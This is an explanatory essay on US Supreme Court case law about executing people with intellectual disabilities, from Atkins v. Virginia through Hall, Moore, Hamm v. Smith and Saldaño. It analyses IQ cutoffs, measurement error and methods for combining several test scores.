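Stevens opened by writing that people with intellectual disabilities who meet the law's requirements for criminal responsibility should be tried and punished. He accepted that they often know right from wrong and are competent to stand trial. He thought their disabilities reduced their blame but did not excuse them.

A defendant with an IQ of 62 who meets the clinical definition of intellectual disability and is competent to stand trial can plead guilty, or insist on a trial and choose whether to testify. If the jury convicts him, the judge can sentence him to life in prison. *Atkins* rules out only his execution. It is not grounds for cancelling his will or managing his property, and anyone who thinks he cannot make a will has to prove that separately.

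Eighteenth-century English law spared "idiots" punishment for their crimes but, as Scalia noted, they often ended up in confinement or as wards of the state. In Virginia, such classifications have had very different effects. In 1927 officials relied on Carrie Buck's supposed feeble-mindedness to sterilise her, regardless of her consent. After 2002 the state could not execute a prisoner found to be intellectually disabled, and prisoners sought that finding themselves.

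Wrongly placing a man in the protected group also harms him less than wrongly placing him below a cutoff for legal capacity. In the first case he spends his life in prison instead of facing execution, while in the second he loses the right to make decisions he could have made. A status rule is therefore easier to defend as a limit on punishment than as a test of who may sign a contract, and *Atkins* is not a precedent for using it as such a test.

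The exemption might still demean the people it protects. Holding people fully responsible is one way of respecting them, and a rule that nobody with an intellectual disability can ever be among the most blameworthy seems to treat them all as lesser moral agents. Scalia came close to this objection when he called the rule implausible as a moral conclusion, but he was not defending the dignity of people with intellectual disabilities, whom he described as "childlike".

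One reply is that the Court had already spared accomplices who neither killed nor meant to kill, and few people would say that this insults them. The comparison is imperfect, because accomplices are spared for their conduct, while Atkins spares people because of their intellectual disability. The argument from wrongful sentences avoids this difficulty, since it concerns how trials go wrong and would hold even if every defendant were equally to blame. In Virginia, at least, a defendant who found the label insulting could choose not to claim it.

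### Fifty states, many definitions

In Atkins, the U.S. Supreme Court did not say exactly who counts as intellectually disabled. Justice Stevens quoted two versions of the three-part clinical definition in a footnote. He noted that clinicians typically describe the disability as mild at IQs from 50–55 up to "approximately 70", and in another footnote he gave the usual cutoff as between 70 and 75. He left enforcement to the states.

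Virginia's legislators adopted a similar definition, with a cutoff IQ score of 70. Defendants had to prove on the balance of probabilities that they met it, whereas Georgia required proof beyond reasonable doubt. Some states treated 70 as a strict cutoff, a practice the Court did not address until 2014.

Scalia had predicted that prisoners would fake disability because they had nothing to lose. Blume, Johnson and Seeds, in *An Empirical Look at Atkins v. Virginia* (2009), checked this against 234 decided cases. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Intellectual Disability*, they estimated that about 7% of death row prisoners had made a claim and found that nearly 40% of claims had succeeded. Rehnquist's dissent had cited an estimate that up to 10% of death row prisoners were intellectually disabled. The share who made a claim was below that estimate, so there was no flood of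 claims, although some claimants may still have exaggerated.

A later study by Blume, Johnson and colleagues, *A Tale of Two (and Possibly Three) Atkins* (2014), covered 371 claims made between 2002 and 2013, and 55% of them succeeded. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Law Reviews Disparities in Determinations of Intellectual Disability* gives success rates for four states.

| State | Claims that succeeded |
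|---|---|
| North Carolina | 82% |
| Mississippi | 57% |
| Georgia | 11% |
| Florida | 0% |

Some of this variation could come from small numbers or from lawyers bringing weaker claims in some states, but it is hard to believe that nearly all the genuine cases were in North Carolina and none in Florida. The 2009 study concluded that departures from the clinical definitions noticeably affected results. The Marshall Project's *The Life-or-Death Test* (2015) reports that in January 2015 Georgia executed Warren Hill, whose lawyers put his IQ at 70.

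The Death Penalty Information Center, which is critical of how states apply the death penalty, counts more than 140 prisoners whose death sentences were replaced by life in prison because of *Atkins*. It also counts at least 28 prisoners whom states executed after the ruling even though they very likely met the clinical definition of intellectual disability.

### What happened to Daryl Atkins

The justices had not decided whether Atkins himself was intellectually disabled, so Virginia held a trial on that question in 2005. By then his IQ scores had risen. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Virginia Insists on Execution Even in "Close Case" of Mental Retardation* (2005) lists a score of 59 from 1998 and later scores of 67 and 74. Buncombe's *'Retarded' killer faces return to death row after raising IQ* (2005) also reports a 76.

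With a standard error of 3 points on each test, two scores for the same person typically differ by about 4 points through chance. A rise of 17 points is four times that, so something besides chance must have been at work. Nelson offered several explanations:

- **Practice.** Atkins had taken the test repeatedly. In 2004 Samenow gave him the WAIS-III two days after another psychologist had done so, and later conceded that this was not generally accepted practice.
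- **Old norms.** The test was ageing. Its norms dated from 1995, so Flynn's correction would take about 2.7 points off a score from 2004 and turn a 74 into 71.3, still above Virginia's line.
- **Stimulation.** Nelson thought that Atkins had received more intellectual stimulation in prison than in his late teens, because he was in constant contact with his lawyers. He had practised reading and writing and learned abstract legal ideas.

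If Nelson was right about the lawyers, Atkins's own case, which spared other prisoners, had helped to raise his score above the cutoff. The defence argued that the jury should consider what he was like at 18. But nobody had tested his IQ before 1998, when he was about 20, so the jurors had to judge his childhood from other evidence. His mother and teachers described a boy who never finished high school, could not get a driver's licence and lost his place on the football team because he could not grasp the rules. The prosecutor pointed to the crime, in which Atkins had handled a gun, used a cash machine and picked a remote place for the killing.

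After 13 hours of deliberation, the jury found that Atkins was not intellectually disabled, and a judge set his execution for December, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. Virginia's Supreme Court overturned the finding the following year. In *Daryl Renard Atkins v. Commonwealth of Virginia*, Justice Cynthia Kinser (2006) held that Samenow should not have testified as an expert, because state law required skill in measuring adaptive behaviour and he had never given a standard test of it. She also held that the trial judge should not have told the jurors that an earlier jury had sentenced Atkins to death, and she ordered a new hearing.

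It never took place. Atkins's lawyers had learned of a 1997 session in which prosecutors prepared Jones to testify. The prosecution had switched off the tape recorder for 16 minutes while Jones acted out the killing with officials and changed his story. His account mattered because only the man who fired could receive the death penalty. In January 2008 the trial judge ruled that prosecutors had improperly withheld this evidence, and he replaced the death sentence with life without parole. Two years later a three-judge panel found no evidence to support professional misconduct charges against the prosecutor, according to a news report copied into the forum thread *Atkins (can't execute the retarded) gets life*.

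The state asked Virginia's Supreme Court to force the judge to restore the death sentence and hold the disability hearing. The court refused by five votes to two, HeraldNet's *Life for man who led to ban on executing retarded* (2009) reports. Chief Justice Leroy Hassell wrote the opinion, *In re Commonwealth of Virginia* (2009). He was one of the two judges who had wanted to spare Atkins in 2000 because of his disability, but the life sentence he now left in place rested on the hidden evidence. No court ever finally decided whether Daryl Atkins was intellectually disabled.

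## Hall v. Florida: the rejection of a fixed cutoff at 70

The Virginia jurors deciding whether Daryl Atkins was intellectually disabled heard how he had coped at school, at home and on the football team. Florida's courts would not weigh such evidence unless a prisoner first produced an IQ score of 70 or below, and the lowest score they accepted for Freddie Lee Hall was 71.

In 1978 Hall and an accomplice kidnapped, raped and murdered Karol Hurst, who was 21 and pregnant. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014), Hall's teachers repeatedly identified him as "mentally retarded" when he was a child, and his mother beat him for being slow. Years before *Atkins*, a Florida judge found substantial evidence that Hall had been intellectually disabled all his life, but still sentenced him to death. In 2004 Hall challenged his death sentence under *Atkins*. The state replied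 that his IQ scores were too high for him to count as intellectually disabled.

### How Florida's rule worked

Florida's statute followed the three-part clinical definition and set the intellectual limit at two standard deviations below the mean, or about 70, though it did not state that number. The legislature's staff noted in 2001 that the limit could extend to 75. In *Cherry v. State* (2007), the Florida Supreme Court made the limit rigid. It held that someone who scored above 70 was not intellectually disabled and could not use school records, medical histories or family testimony to show otherwise.

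Hall had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. The trial court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, which left seven between 71 and 80. If the lowest of those seven had been 70 instead of 71, the court would have had to consider evidence of how he functioned in daily life.

### Two faults in the rule

In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule, five to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote for the majority, found two faults in it.

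One fault was that Florida treated a score as conclusive when clinicians would have looked further. Kennedy quoted the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, according to which a person who scores above 70 may have such severe adaptive problems that he functions like someone with a lower score. Suppose a man scores 73 but cannot handle money, travel alone or keep a job. A clinician might well diagnose an intellectual disability, but a Florida judge had to reject his claim on the score alone. The rule would have this fault even if IQ tests were perfectly accurate.

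Florida also ignored the test's imprecision. For a score of 71, Kennedy gave a 68% confidence interval of 68.5 to 73.5 and a 95% interval of 66 to 76, which implies a standard error of 2.5 points. The table applies the same error to other scores. Its last column treats the error as a bell curve centred on the score, as Justice Samuel Alito did in his dissent, and leaves out any other evidence about the person.

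| Score | 68% interval | 95% interval | Chance that the true score is 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 68.5 to 73.5 | 66 to 76 | 34% |
| 73 | 70.5 to 75.5 | 68 to 78 | 12% |
| 75 | 72.5 to 77.5 | 70 to 80 | 2% |
| 76 | 73.5 to 78.5 | 71 to 81 | 1% |

A prisoner who scored 71 did not meet Florida's cutoff of 70, although there was about a one in three chance that his true score was 70 or lower. A score of 70 met the cutoff, even though the prisoner's true score was as likely to be above 70 as below it.

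Kennedy wrote that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." He called an IQ score "of considerable significance" but wanted judges to read it as a range, as the people who design the tests do.

Kennedy also argued that American society had rejected rules like Florida's. He counted at most nine states with a strict cutoff at 70, and 41 in which a score of 71 would not automatically expose a prisoner to execution. But 19 of the 41 had abolished or suspended the death penalty, and Alito excluded them. Of the remaining 31 states, he found that 12 took measurement error into account, 10 did not require it, and nine had no clear position. Alito's count is better because a state that executes nobody has had no reason to decide how its judges should read a score of 71. Kennedy's argument about the tests' measurement error does not depend on how many states agreed with it.

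### What the Court decided

Hall v. Florida requires that a defendant whose score falls within the test's margin of error be allowed to present other evidence of intellectual disability, including evidence of adaptive deficits. That holding is narrower than suggested by the opinion's statement that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number." Kennedy left open whether Hall was intellectually disabled, writing that he "may or may not be."

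The Court did not rule on fixed cutoffs of 75 or higher because Hall's lawyers did not challenge the states that used them, as SCOTUSblog pointed out at the time. The Court also did not decide how judges should combine several scores. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court says IQ cannot determine mental fitness in capital cases* (2014) reported that the decision gave new hope to prisoners in Florida and at least eight other states.

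### Alito's objections

Alito thought the majority had replaced the standards of American society with those of professional societies, which at best represent "a small professional elite". He warned that these societies change their positions. AAIDD, under its earlier name, raised its cutoff from 70 to a range of 70 to 75 in 1992, then returned to about 70 in 2002. Judges would have to follow each revision or decide which ones were sound, and they would have to choose a side whenever two professional bodies disagreed. Clinicians also write their definitions for other purposes, such as deciding who needs social services.

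The association's much larger change in 1973, when it lowered the cutoff from 85 to 70, supports this objection better than Alito's own example. But the objection applies to only half of Kennedy's reasoning, in which he took from the manuals the idea that severe adaptive problems can matter more than a score slightly above 70. It does not apply to the half about measurement error, which depends on the test's reliability and not on what a committee of psychiatrists decides.

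Alito also argued that Florida already dealt with measurement error by letting prisoners take as many tests as they liked. Suppose a prisoner's true score is 68 and the standard error is 2.5. He has about a 21% chance of scoring above 70 on one test, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so on all of four tests if their errors are independent. Several scores above 70 are much better evidence of a true score above 70 than one is. Kennedy said little about this beyond calling the joint analysis of scores "a complicated endeavor".

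Kennedy replied that repeated testing can produce the same wrong result each time if the test is flawed or examiners keep giving it in the same flawed way. Outdated norms, for example, raise every score on the edition that uses them. Alito went too far when he answered that, by this logic, even scores of 90 or 100 would prove nothing. A shared error of three or four points could change the result for a man who scores 72 but not for one who scores 100. Repeated testing also does not fix the first fault. Even if Florida established precisely that a man's true score was 72, a clinician would still want to know how he managed daily life.

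The dissent's last main objection concerned the burden of proof. States may require a prisoner to show that he is more likely than not to be disabled. Alito calculated that a man who scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 has only about a 17% chance of a true score of 70 or below, and he objected that the majority let such a man present further evidence of disability. But the prisoner still has to prove his disability with that evidence, and when the penalty is death, a 17% chance is a good reason to hear it.

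### From a score of 75 to the Texas factors

A year later, in *Brumfield v. Cain* (2015), the Court relied on *Hall* to find that a Louisiana court had been unreasonable in concluding that a prisoner's score of 75 ruled out intellectual disability. With a standard error of 2.5, 75 is the highest whole-number score whose 95% interval still includes 70.

Texas judges did hear evidence about a prisoner's life, but they judged it by their own standards. In 1980, when he was 20, Bobby James Moore shot and killed a clerk during a supermarket robbery in Houston. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. Texas* (2017), at 13 he did not understand the days of the week or that subtraction is the reverse of addition. He left school after failing every subject in the ninth grade. He later lived on the streets and ate from trash cans, even after getting food poisoning twice.

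A Texas trial judge accepted six of Moore's IQ scores, which averaged 70.66, and recommended sparing him from execution. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, accepted only two, a 78 and a 74. The error range for the 78 was 73 to 83, entirely above 70, while the range for the 74 was 69 to 79. The court discounted the low end of the second range because Moore had shown signs of depression when he took that test on death row, which might have lowered his score.

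Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for five of the eight justices then on the Court, held that the Texas court could not use other sources of imprecision to narrow the range that came from the test itself. Because that range reached 70, the court had to go on to consider Moore's adaptive functioning. Chief Justice John Roberts replied in dissent that Texas, unlike Florida, had accounted for the error and then considered where in the range Moore probably belonged. Roberts had a point, since depression can lower a score, so the true figure may be higher. But depression also makes the score less reliable, and a less reliable score is a poor reason to end the inquiry.

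The Texas judges had in fact gone on to consider adaptive functioning, partly by means of seven questions from their 2004 decision in *Ex parte Briseno*:

- Did the people who knew him best when he was growing up think he was intellectually disabled, and treat him accordingly?
- Does he make plans and carry them out, or act on impulse?
- Does he lead others or follow them?
- Does he respond to events rationally, whether or not his behaviour is socially acceptable?
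- Does he answer questions coherently?
- Can he lie effectively?
- Did the crime itself require forethought and complex planning?

The Texas court cited no medical or legal authority for these questions. It wanted to identify the people Texans would agree to exempt from execution, and it suspected that many people with mild disabilities were not among them. But *Atkins* protects everyone with an intellectual disability, including those with mild disabilities, who can often hold a conversation, tell a lie or plan a robbery. The first question also counts against people whose families and teachers did not notice their disability in childhood.

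Ginsburg wrote that the factors relied on "lay stereotypes". Texas itself used current medical standards to diagnose young offenders, and its rules for schoolchildren were less demanding than its rules for prisoners facing death. All eight justices rejected the factors, including the three who would have upheld Moore's sentence because of his IQ scores.

Ginsburg also faulted the Texas judges for weighing Moore's strengths against his deficits. They had noted that he mowed lawns, played pool for money and survived on the streets. Clinicians focus on what a person cannot do, because someone may be good at one thing and still need help with many others. They are also wary of evidence from prison, where inmates make few daily decisions for themselves.

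Roberts objected that the majority told states not to "overemphasize" strengths without saying how much emphasis was too much. He added that the manuals disagree about prison behaviour, since AAIDD's guide advises against relying on it, whereas the psychiatrists' manual calls for supporting evidence from outside prison where possible. His objection is a stronger version of Alito's complaint in *Hall*, because the margin of error can be calculated but there is no formula for how much weight a man's ability to mow lawns should have in a judge's decision.

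### The second *Moore* decision

The Texas court reconsidered, said it had abandoned the seven factors, and again found that Moore was not intellectually disabled. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing oral argument. By then the local prosecutor agreed that Moore was disabled, and the state's attorney general had stepped in to defend the death sentence.

The justices found that the Texas judges had reused the old factors in new wording. The judges had treated Moore's refusal to mop up spilled oatmeal in prison as a sign that he influenced others and stood up to authority. They had cited the wig he wore during the robbery as evidence of planning, and suggested that having had a girlfriend and a job was evidence against a disability. The American Psychological Association had told the Court that between 9% and 40% of people with intellectual disabilities have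 some kind of paid work.

This time the Court decided the question itself, holding that Moore had shown he was intellectually disabled. According to The Texas Tribune's *For the second time, U.S. Supreme Court reverses death sentence decision* (2019), Roberts still thought the 2017 ruling lacked clarity but found it "easy to see" that the Texas court had misapplied it. Alito, Thomas and Gorsuch dissented. Alito wrote that the Court had given Texas no clear rule to follow and that deciding the facts of Moore's case was not the justices' job.

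### Does a cutoff of 70 survive?

When the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Joseph Smith's case in May 2026, six justices gave two incompatible accounts of *Hall*. Alito, with Roberts, Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote that a state may still require a prisoner to prove an IQ of 70 or below. On this reading, *Hall* only stops judges from treating a single score as final without its margin of error. Alito relied on a passage in which Kennedy said that Florida's statute could be consistent with *Atkins* because nothing in it prevented courts from considering measurement error. He argued that Kennedy could not have written this if a cutoff of 70 could never decide a case.

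Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, read *Hall* to mean that no score near the cutoff can settle the matter. All seven of Hall's admitted scores were above 70, and the Court still held that he must be able to present evidence of his adaptive deficits. Kennedy had also written that it was "not sound" to let one factor decide a diagnosis with several connected parts. The other three justices took neither side.

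The choice between these readings matters for the man who scores 73 and cannot manage daily life. Both let him present evidence about his life. Under Sotomayor's, a judge can weigh that evidence together with the score and find him disabled. Under Alito's, he must still prove that his IQ is 70 or below, and Alito reads *Moore* as forbidding judges to use facts about a prisoner's life to decide where in the range his true score lies. If the 73 is his only score, there is about a 12% chance that he meets the cutoff, and evidence about his life cannot raise that chance, so the hearing that *Hall* guaranteed him would be almost useless.

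Alito understood *Hall* differently when the Court decided it in 2014. In his dissent, he complained that the Court now allowed evidence of adaptive deficits to establish a disability even when a prisoner had failed to prove that his intellectual functioning was low enough. That description fits Kennedy's opinion better than the one Alito gave in 2026. Kennedy expressly said that someone who scores between 70 and 75 may show intellectual disability with additional evidence about adaptive functioning. The passage about Florida's statute shows only that a state may put 70 in its definition, and Alito reads more into it than that.

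Sotomayor's reading also has a problem, because a court needs to know when a score is too high for further evidence to matter. *Hall* suggests a limit of 75 but does not require it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) also uses 75 to describe which prisoners may rely on evidence of adaptive deficits. The federal government asked the justices in Smith's case to overrule both *Hall* and *Moore*, but the dismissal left both in force.

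### Hall, Moore and the older Florida sentences

Neither man was executed. The Florida Supreme Court found in 2016 that Hall was intellectually disabled and ordered a life sentence. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals changed Moore's sentence to life in prison in November 2019, and the state's parole board approved his release the following year.

Other Florida prisoners' sentences were already final when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Hall* in May 2014. In *Walls v. State* (2016), the Florida Supreme Court allowed them to rely on *Hall*. It reversed itself in *Phillips v. State* (2020), after several of its judges had been replaced, and held that *Hall* had merely refined the procedure for applying *Atkins*. A prisoner with an older sentence and a lowest score of 71 can therefore still lose under the strict cutoff, although Hall escaped execution with the same score. The Florida court's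 distinction is hard to defend, because Kennedy struck down the cutoff for creating an unacceptable risk of executing people with intellectual disabilities, and that risk is no smaller for a man whose sentence became final before 2014.

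## Hamm v. Smith: five scores and no rule for combining them

*Hall v. Florida* requires judges to allow for the error in a single score just above 70, but prisoners who claim an intellectual disability have usually taken several tests. Joseph Smith, who was on death row in Alabama, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. All five scores are above 70, but with a standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval for every score except the 78 includes 70.

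### How the lower courts found Smith intellectually disabled

In 1997 Smith and a friend lured Durk Van Dam to an isolated place to rob him, then beat him and attacked him with a power saw until he died. At Smith's sentencing, his lawyers presented the score of 72 and school records with two earlier scores, 75 and 74. His school had classified him as "educable mentally retarded" in the seventh grade. The judge sentenced Smith to death.

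After *Atkins*, Alabama's courts required prisoners to prove both an IQ of 70 or below and adaptive deficits, and they rejected Smith's claim without a hearing. In 2015 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ordered a federal trial judge to reexamine the evidence. Each side then hired an expert to retest Smith, who scored 74 with the state's expert, King, and 78 with his own, Fabian.

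King thought Smith's uneven results across the parts of the test pointed to a learning disability, and that his real ability was in the low average range. Fabian considered the scores together with Smith's schoolwork and executive functioning, and found them consistent with intellectual disability. Both accepted that Smith's 11th-grade reading level was unusual for someone with an intellectual disability.

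The trial judge called it a "close case". Because the scores did not settle it, the judge considered how Smith had lived, including his trouble living independently, keeping a bank account and buying groceries. In 2021 the judge found him intellectually disabled and set aside the death sentence. The judge acknowledged that the result depended largely on which expert to believe.

The Eleventh Circuit upheld that decision in 2023 on the questionable ground that Smith only had to show that the range around his lowest score reached 70. That score was 72, so a margin of error of 3 points extended the range down to 69. On 4 November 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court set the ruling aside because it was unclear whether the appeals judges had treated the 69 as decisive or had weighed all the evidence. Ten days later the judges replied that they had taken a "holistic approach" and again ruled for Smith.

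Alabama appealed, and in June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide "whether and how" courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores. On 21 May 2026 the Court voted five to four to dismiss the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have agreed to hear the case. The dismissal left the Eleventh Circuit's ruling in place, so Alabama cannot execute Smith, but it set no precedent for other prisoners.

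### The lowest, highest and middle scores

Justice Samuel Alito devoted much of his dissent to the figure of 69. The true score is more likely to lie near the middle of a confidence interval than at its ends, so the Eleventh Circuit had picked an unlikely value from the range around Smith's lowest score. Alito imagined a defendant who takes a test every year from first grade through twelfth. Five of his scores are 100, five are in the 90s, one is in the 80s and one is 71. The range around the 71 runs from 68 to 74, so under the 2023 reasoning a judge would have to ignore the eleven higher scores and examine how the defendant copes with daily life.

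The example is a convincing argument against using only the lowest score. But Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Court had already set aside the 2023 decision and that the Eleventh Circuit had since expressly rejected such a rule.

Alabama made the opposite mistake when it suggested that a court could look only at Smith's highest score, 78. Its lawyer argued that tests are more likely to underestimate a person's IQ than to overestimate it. According to Law360's *High Court Mulls IQ Standards In Death Penalty Cases*, Chief Justice John Roberts said this might seem "a little results-oriented".

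Alito defended part of the idea, citing psychologists who say that anxiety, lack of sleep or deliberate failure can lower a score, while nothing would make it too high. That last claim is wrong, since old norms, repeated practice and chance can all raise scores. If someone takes five tests with a standard error of 3 points, chance alone will on average put the highest result about 3.5 points above the true score and the lowest about 3.5 points below it.

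The mean and the median avoid these biases. Smith's scores add up to 373, so the mean is 74.6, and the median is 74. The Alabama Department of Corrections' *Hamm v. Smith Cert Petition* (2025) argued that five scores are more accurate than one. This is right for random errors. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is 3/√5, or 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of 72.0 to 77.2. But averaging would not remove an error that affects every test in the same direction.

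### Why a composite is lower than the mean

Alito considered a composite score the most rigorous method, though he did not print a formula. Weber, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simple Averaging*, give one. If all the tests have the same standard deviation, and every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, it simplifies to:

composite = 100 + 15 × (sum of the standardised deviations) ÷ √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)

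Here *n* is the number of tests, and a standardised deviation is the score minus 100, divided by 15. Smith's five deviations are −1.67, −1.73, −1.87, −1.47 and −1.73, which add up to −8.47.

The opinions do not give a correlation between Smith's tests, so any figure is an assumption. With *r* = 0.9, the divisor is √(5 + 20 × 0.9), or 4.80. Smith is then 1.77 standard deviations below average, and his composite is about 73.5. With *r* = 0.8, the divisor falls to 4.58 and the composite to about 72.3. The composite would reach 70 only if the correlation were as low as 0.65.

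If the tests correlated perfectly, the divisor would be 5 and the composite would equal the mean. At any lower correlation, some people who do badly on one test do better on another, so few people do badly on all five. Someone who does therefore ranks lower in the population than the mean of his scores suggests. Weber and colleagues compare this to a talent show, where impressing every juror is harder if their tastes differ. The same effect puts the composite above the mean for people whose scores average more than 100.

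The mean estimates what Smith would typically score on such tests, while the composite estimates his rank among people who take all five. The mean therefore fits Alito's idea of a "true" IQ. But the clinical cutoff of two standard deviations below average is a rank, so the composite is closer to the clinical definition.

The difference between an average and a composite score is easy to overlook. Weber and colleagues asked 75 people with some training in psychology, most of them students, to combine three IQ scores. Of these, 58 took the average, and nobody reported considering the correlations between the scores. Sotomayor cited a brief in which the AAIDD says that when a person's reported scores are all low, their true score may be further from 100 than those scores, and calls this regression to the mean. This conclusion holds for composite scores, but regression to the mean doesn't explain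 it, because it has the opposite effect. People with an extreme score tend to score closer to 100 the next time.

Alito would let a court reject a claim if the interval around the composite lies entirely above 70. The table gives those intervals, calculated with the reliability formula that Weber and colleagues provide and an assumed standard error of 3 for each test. The interval for the highest score is the one reported in court.

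| Method | Smith's result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the range around the lowest score | 69 | – |
| Composite, correlation 0.8 | 72.3 | 69.4 to 75.2 |
| Composite, correlation 0.9 | 73.5 | 70.8 to 76.3 |
| Median | 74 | – |
| Mean | 74.6 | 72.0 to 77.2 |
| Highest score | 78 | 72 to 83 |

A judge could reject Smith's claim on his scores alone if the correlation between tests were 0.9, but not if it were 0.8. Even when people retook the WAIS-5 after about a month, their scores correlated at only 0.93. Smith took his tests over 35 years, so the correlation for his tests is probably lower, but experts would have to estimate how much lower.

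### Alito's case for a number

A fixed method would make results more predictable. Alito argued that capital punishment law requires "clear and objective standards" and that Smith's lawyer had not offered any. At the hearing, the lawyer conceded that several high scores could settle a case despite one score of 71, but moments later he suggested that judges must look at other evidence whenever the range around any score falls below 70. Asked when scores alone could be conclusive, he said only that Smith was "not in the same time zone" as a defendant whose scores would be.

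Alito expected that without a number, trials would become "battles of experts", in which a prisoner lives or dies depending on which psychologist the judge finds more credible. Smith's trial judge had made the same point. A rule for combining scores would at least ensure that prisoners with the same results on the same tests are treated alike, whatever the judge thinks of them or their crimes.

He also insisted on the burden of proof. The Eleventh Circuit had written that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or below, but Alabama requires a prisoner to show that it probably is. On any of the averages above, Smith's IQ is probably higher than 70. Even the composite of 72.3, with a standard error of about 1.5, leaves only about a 6% chance that his true IQ is 70 or below.

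Alito argues that the Court chose a categorical rule in *Atkins* and should apply it as one. Before *Atkins*, jurors decided case by case how much a defendant's disability reduced his blame, and they could ask directly whether he understood what he was doing and could control himself. If judges now decide mainly on the details of a prisoner's life, they are again judging case by case, but on facts such as whether he cooked his own meals, which have less to do with blame than what jurors considered.

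This is a good reason to prefer a number only if the number is a better measure of blame. It isn't obviously better, since we can't tell from a composite of 73.5 whether Smith could control himself when he attacked Van Dam. Kronick (2025), in *Amicus Brief of Professor Katie Kronick*, told the Court that adaptive functioning matters most for culpability, and warned against reducing the question to a "numerical tally". But if neither kind of evidence measures blame well, a number is at least easier to apply consistently. That is the best argument for a numerical cutoff, and it is stronger when a legislature chooses the method before anyone knows which prisoners it will spare.

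Roberts and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined Alito's account of acceptable methods and his complaint about the lack of a rule, but not his criticism of how the lower courts treated Smith's scores. Only Justice Clarence Thomas joined the whole dissent.

### Sotomayor's case for weighing all the evidence

Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought that the case gave the Court no basis for choosing a formula. Alabama, Smith and the federal government all agreed that the Constitution does not prescribe one. Alabama proposed five methods, including looking for the overlap between the scores' ranges, but admitted that experts had not reached a consensus. It had not asked the trial judge to use any of them. None of the three experts, including the state's own, had calculated a mean, a median or a composite. A judge who wanted to use the composite would have had no evidence about the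 correlation used in the calculation above.

She also relied on clinical practice. The American Psychological Association's handbook, from which Alito took his methods, suggests that clinicians look at the 95% interval for each score and interpret the whole set "using clinical judgment". They would then consider what the person does from day to day, particularly when the scores are close to the boundary.

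She noted that the Court had required judges to consider how Freddie Lee Hall and Bobby James Moore functioned, although neither had an accepted score of 70 or below. Moore's two accepted scores, 74 and 78, were the same as Smith's last two.

Alito answered that if Texas could not use Moore's depression to raise its estimate of his IQ, a judge cannot use Smith's trouble with groceries to lower the estimate of Smith's. The trial judge had written that Smith's "actual functioning" was lower than his scores, which Alito restated as a finding that his "actual" IQ was lower. Alito's objection would be fair if the judge had lowered an IQ estimate, but clinicians distinguish IQ from intellectual functioning, as Kennedy noted in *Hall*. Alabama's definition makes the dispute hard to avoid because it requires "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning" and adds in brackets "an IQ of 70 or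 below".

Sotomayor had a good reply to the worry about battles of experts. One method Alito accepts lets an expert make "a judgment call" about where a defendant's scores cluster, and opposing experts can disagree about that too. A composite score would narrow their disagreement to a few figures, such as the correlation between tests, but would not end it.

Sotomayor was less convincing in saying that lower courts did not need guidance. Smith's lawyers found only 43 cases since 2014 in which judges evaluated several scores, and she saw no serious conflict among them. But Alito quoted a federal appeals judge who wrote earlier in 2026 that a death penalty case before him showed "the need for clarity" on this point. Sotomayor also did not say how high a set of scores must be before evidence about a prisoner's life can no longer help him.

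A state could address much of the concern in both opinions by publishing a method for combining scores and requiring further evidence whenever the resulting interval reaches 70. Prisoners would know in advance whether their scores ruled out their claims, and judges would hear evidence about the lives of prisoners whose scores were near the cutoff. The two sides would still disagree about whether that evidence could outweigh a composite above 70.

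### Thomas would overrule *Atkins*

Thomas wrote a separate dissent, which no other justice joined, calling for the Court to overrule *Atkins*. He argued that the Eighth Amendment originally banned cruel methods of punishment, such as burning people alive, and did not limit who could be executed. The common law spared "idiots", but he equated that group with people whose IQ is around 25, about a third of Smith's. He thought that *Atkins* had produced "only confusion and absurdity", and that nobody could legitimately rely on it when planning a murder. He also objected that *Atkins* degrades people with mild intellectual disabilities by treating them like infants who cannot know better.

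His historical argument does not depend on how anyone combines Smith's scores, and accepting it would end the protection even for a prisoner who scored 55 on every test. The complaint about confusion is weaker, because the Court could reduce it by choosing a rule, as Alito wanted. If the Court overruled *Atkins*, states with their own bans could keep them, but prisoners elsewhere would have to ask jurors for leniency again. Alito warned that petitions to overrule *Atkins*, *Hall* and *Moore* might arrive soon if the Court kept avoiding the question.

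### Saldaño and the rule after the dismissal

A month after dismissing Smith's case, the Court refused to hear one in which the experts agreed. Victor Saldaño had been on death row in Texas since 1996 for robbing and murdering Paul King. After the state sought an execution date in 2021, Saldaño's lawyers submitted an IQ score of 73, and the state's expert tested him and got 74.

According to Sotomayor (2026) in *Saldaño v. Texas*, the investigation found that Saldaño had repeated sixth grade and had difficulty washing, feeding and dressing himself. Cars had hit him twice because he could not follow his family's explanations of how to avoid them. All three experts, including the state's, concluded that he was intellectually disabled. In 2024 he asked the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals for a hearing, with the prosecutors' support. Because he had challenged his sentence before, he had to present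 evidence that, if true, would clearly establish his disability. The court held in a single paragraph that he had not done so.

On 22 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case, without giving reasons. This left the lower court's decision in place but was not a ruling that it was correct. Sotomayor, Jackson and Justice Elena Kagan dissented. NPR (2026) reported that Saldaño is now likely to be executed, although his lawyers said they would keep fighting. Sotomayor pointed out that he could be executed without any court ever deciding whether he is intellectually disabled.

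Smith's lowest score was only a point below Saldaño's 73, and the experts in Smith's case were divided. A hearing saved Smith, because there a judge could compare the experts and listen to people who knew him. Saldaño never had a hearing because the Texas court refused to let a trial judge consider his evidence, so no method for combining scores would have helped him.

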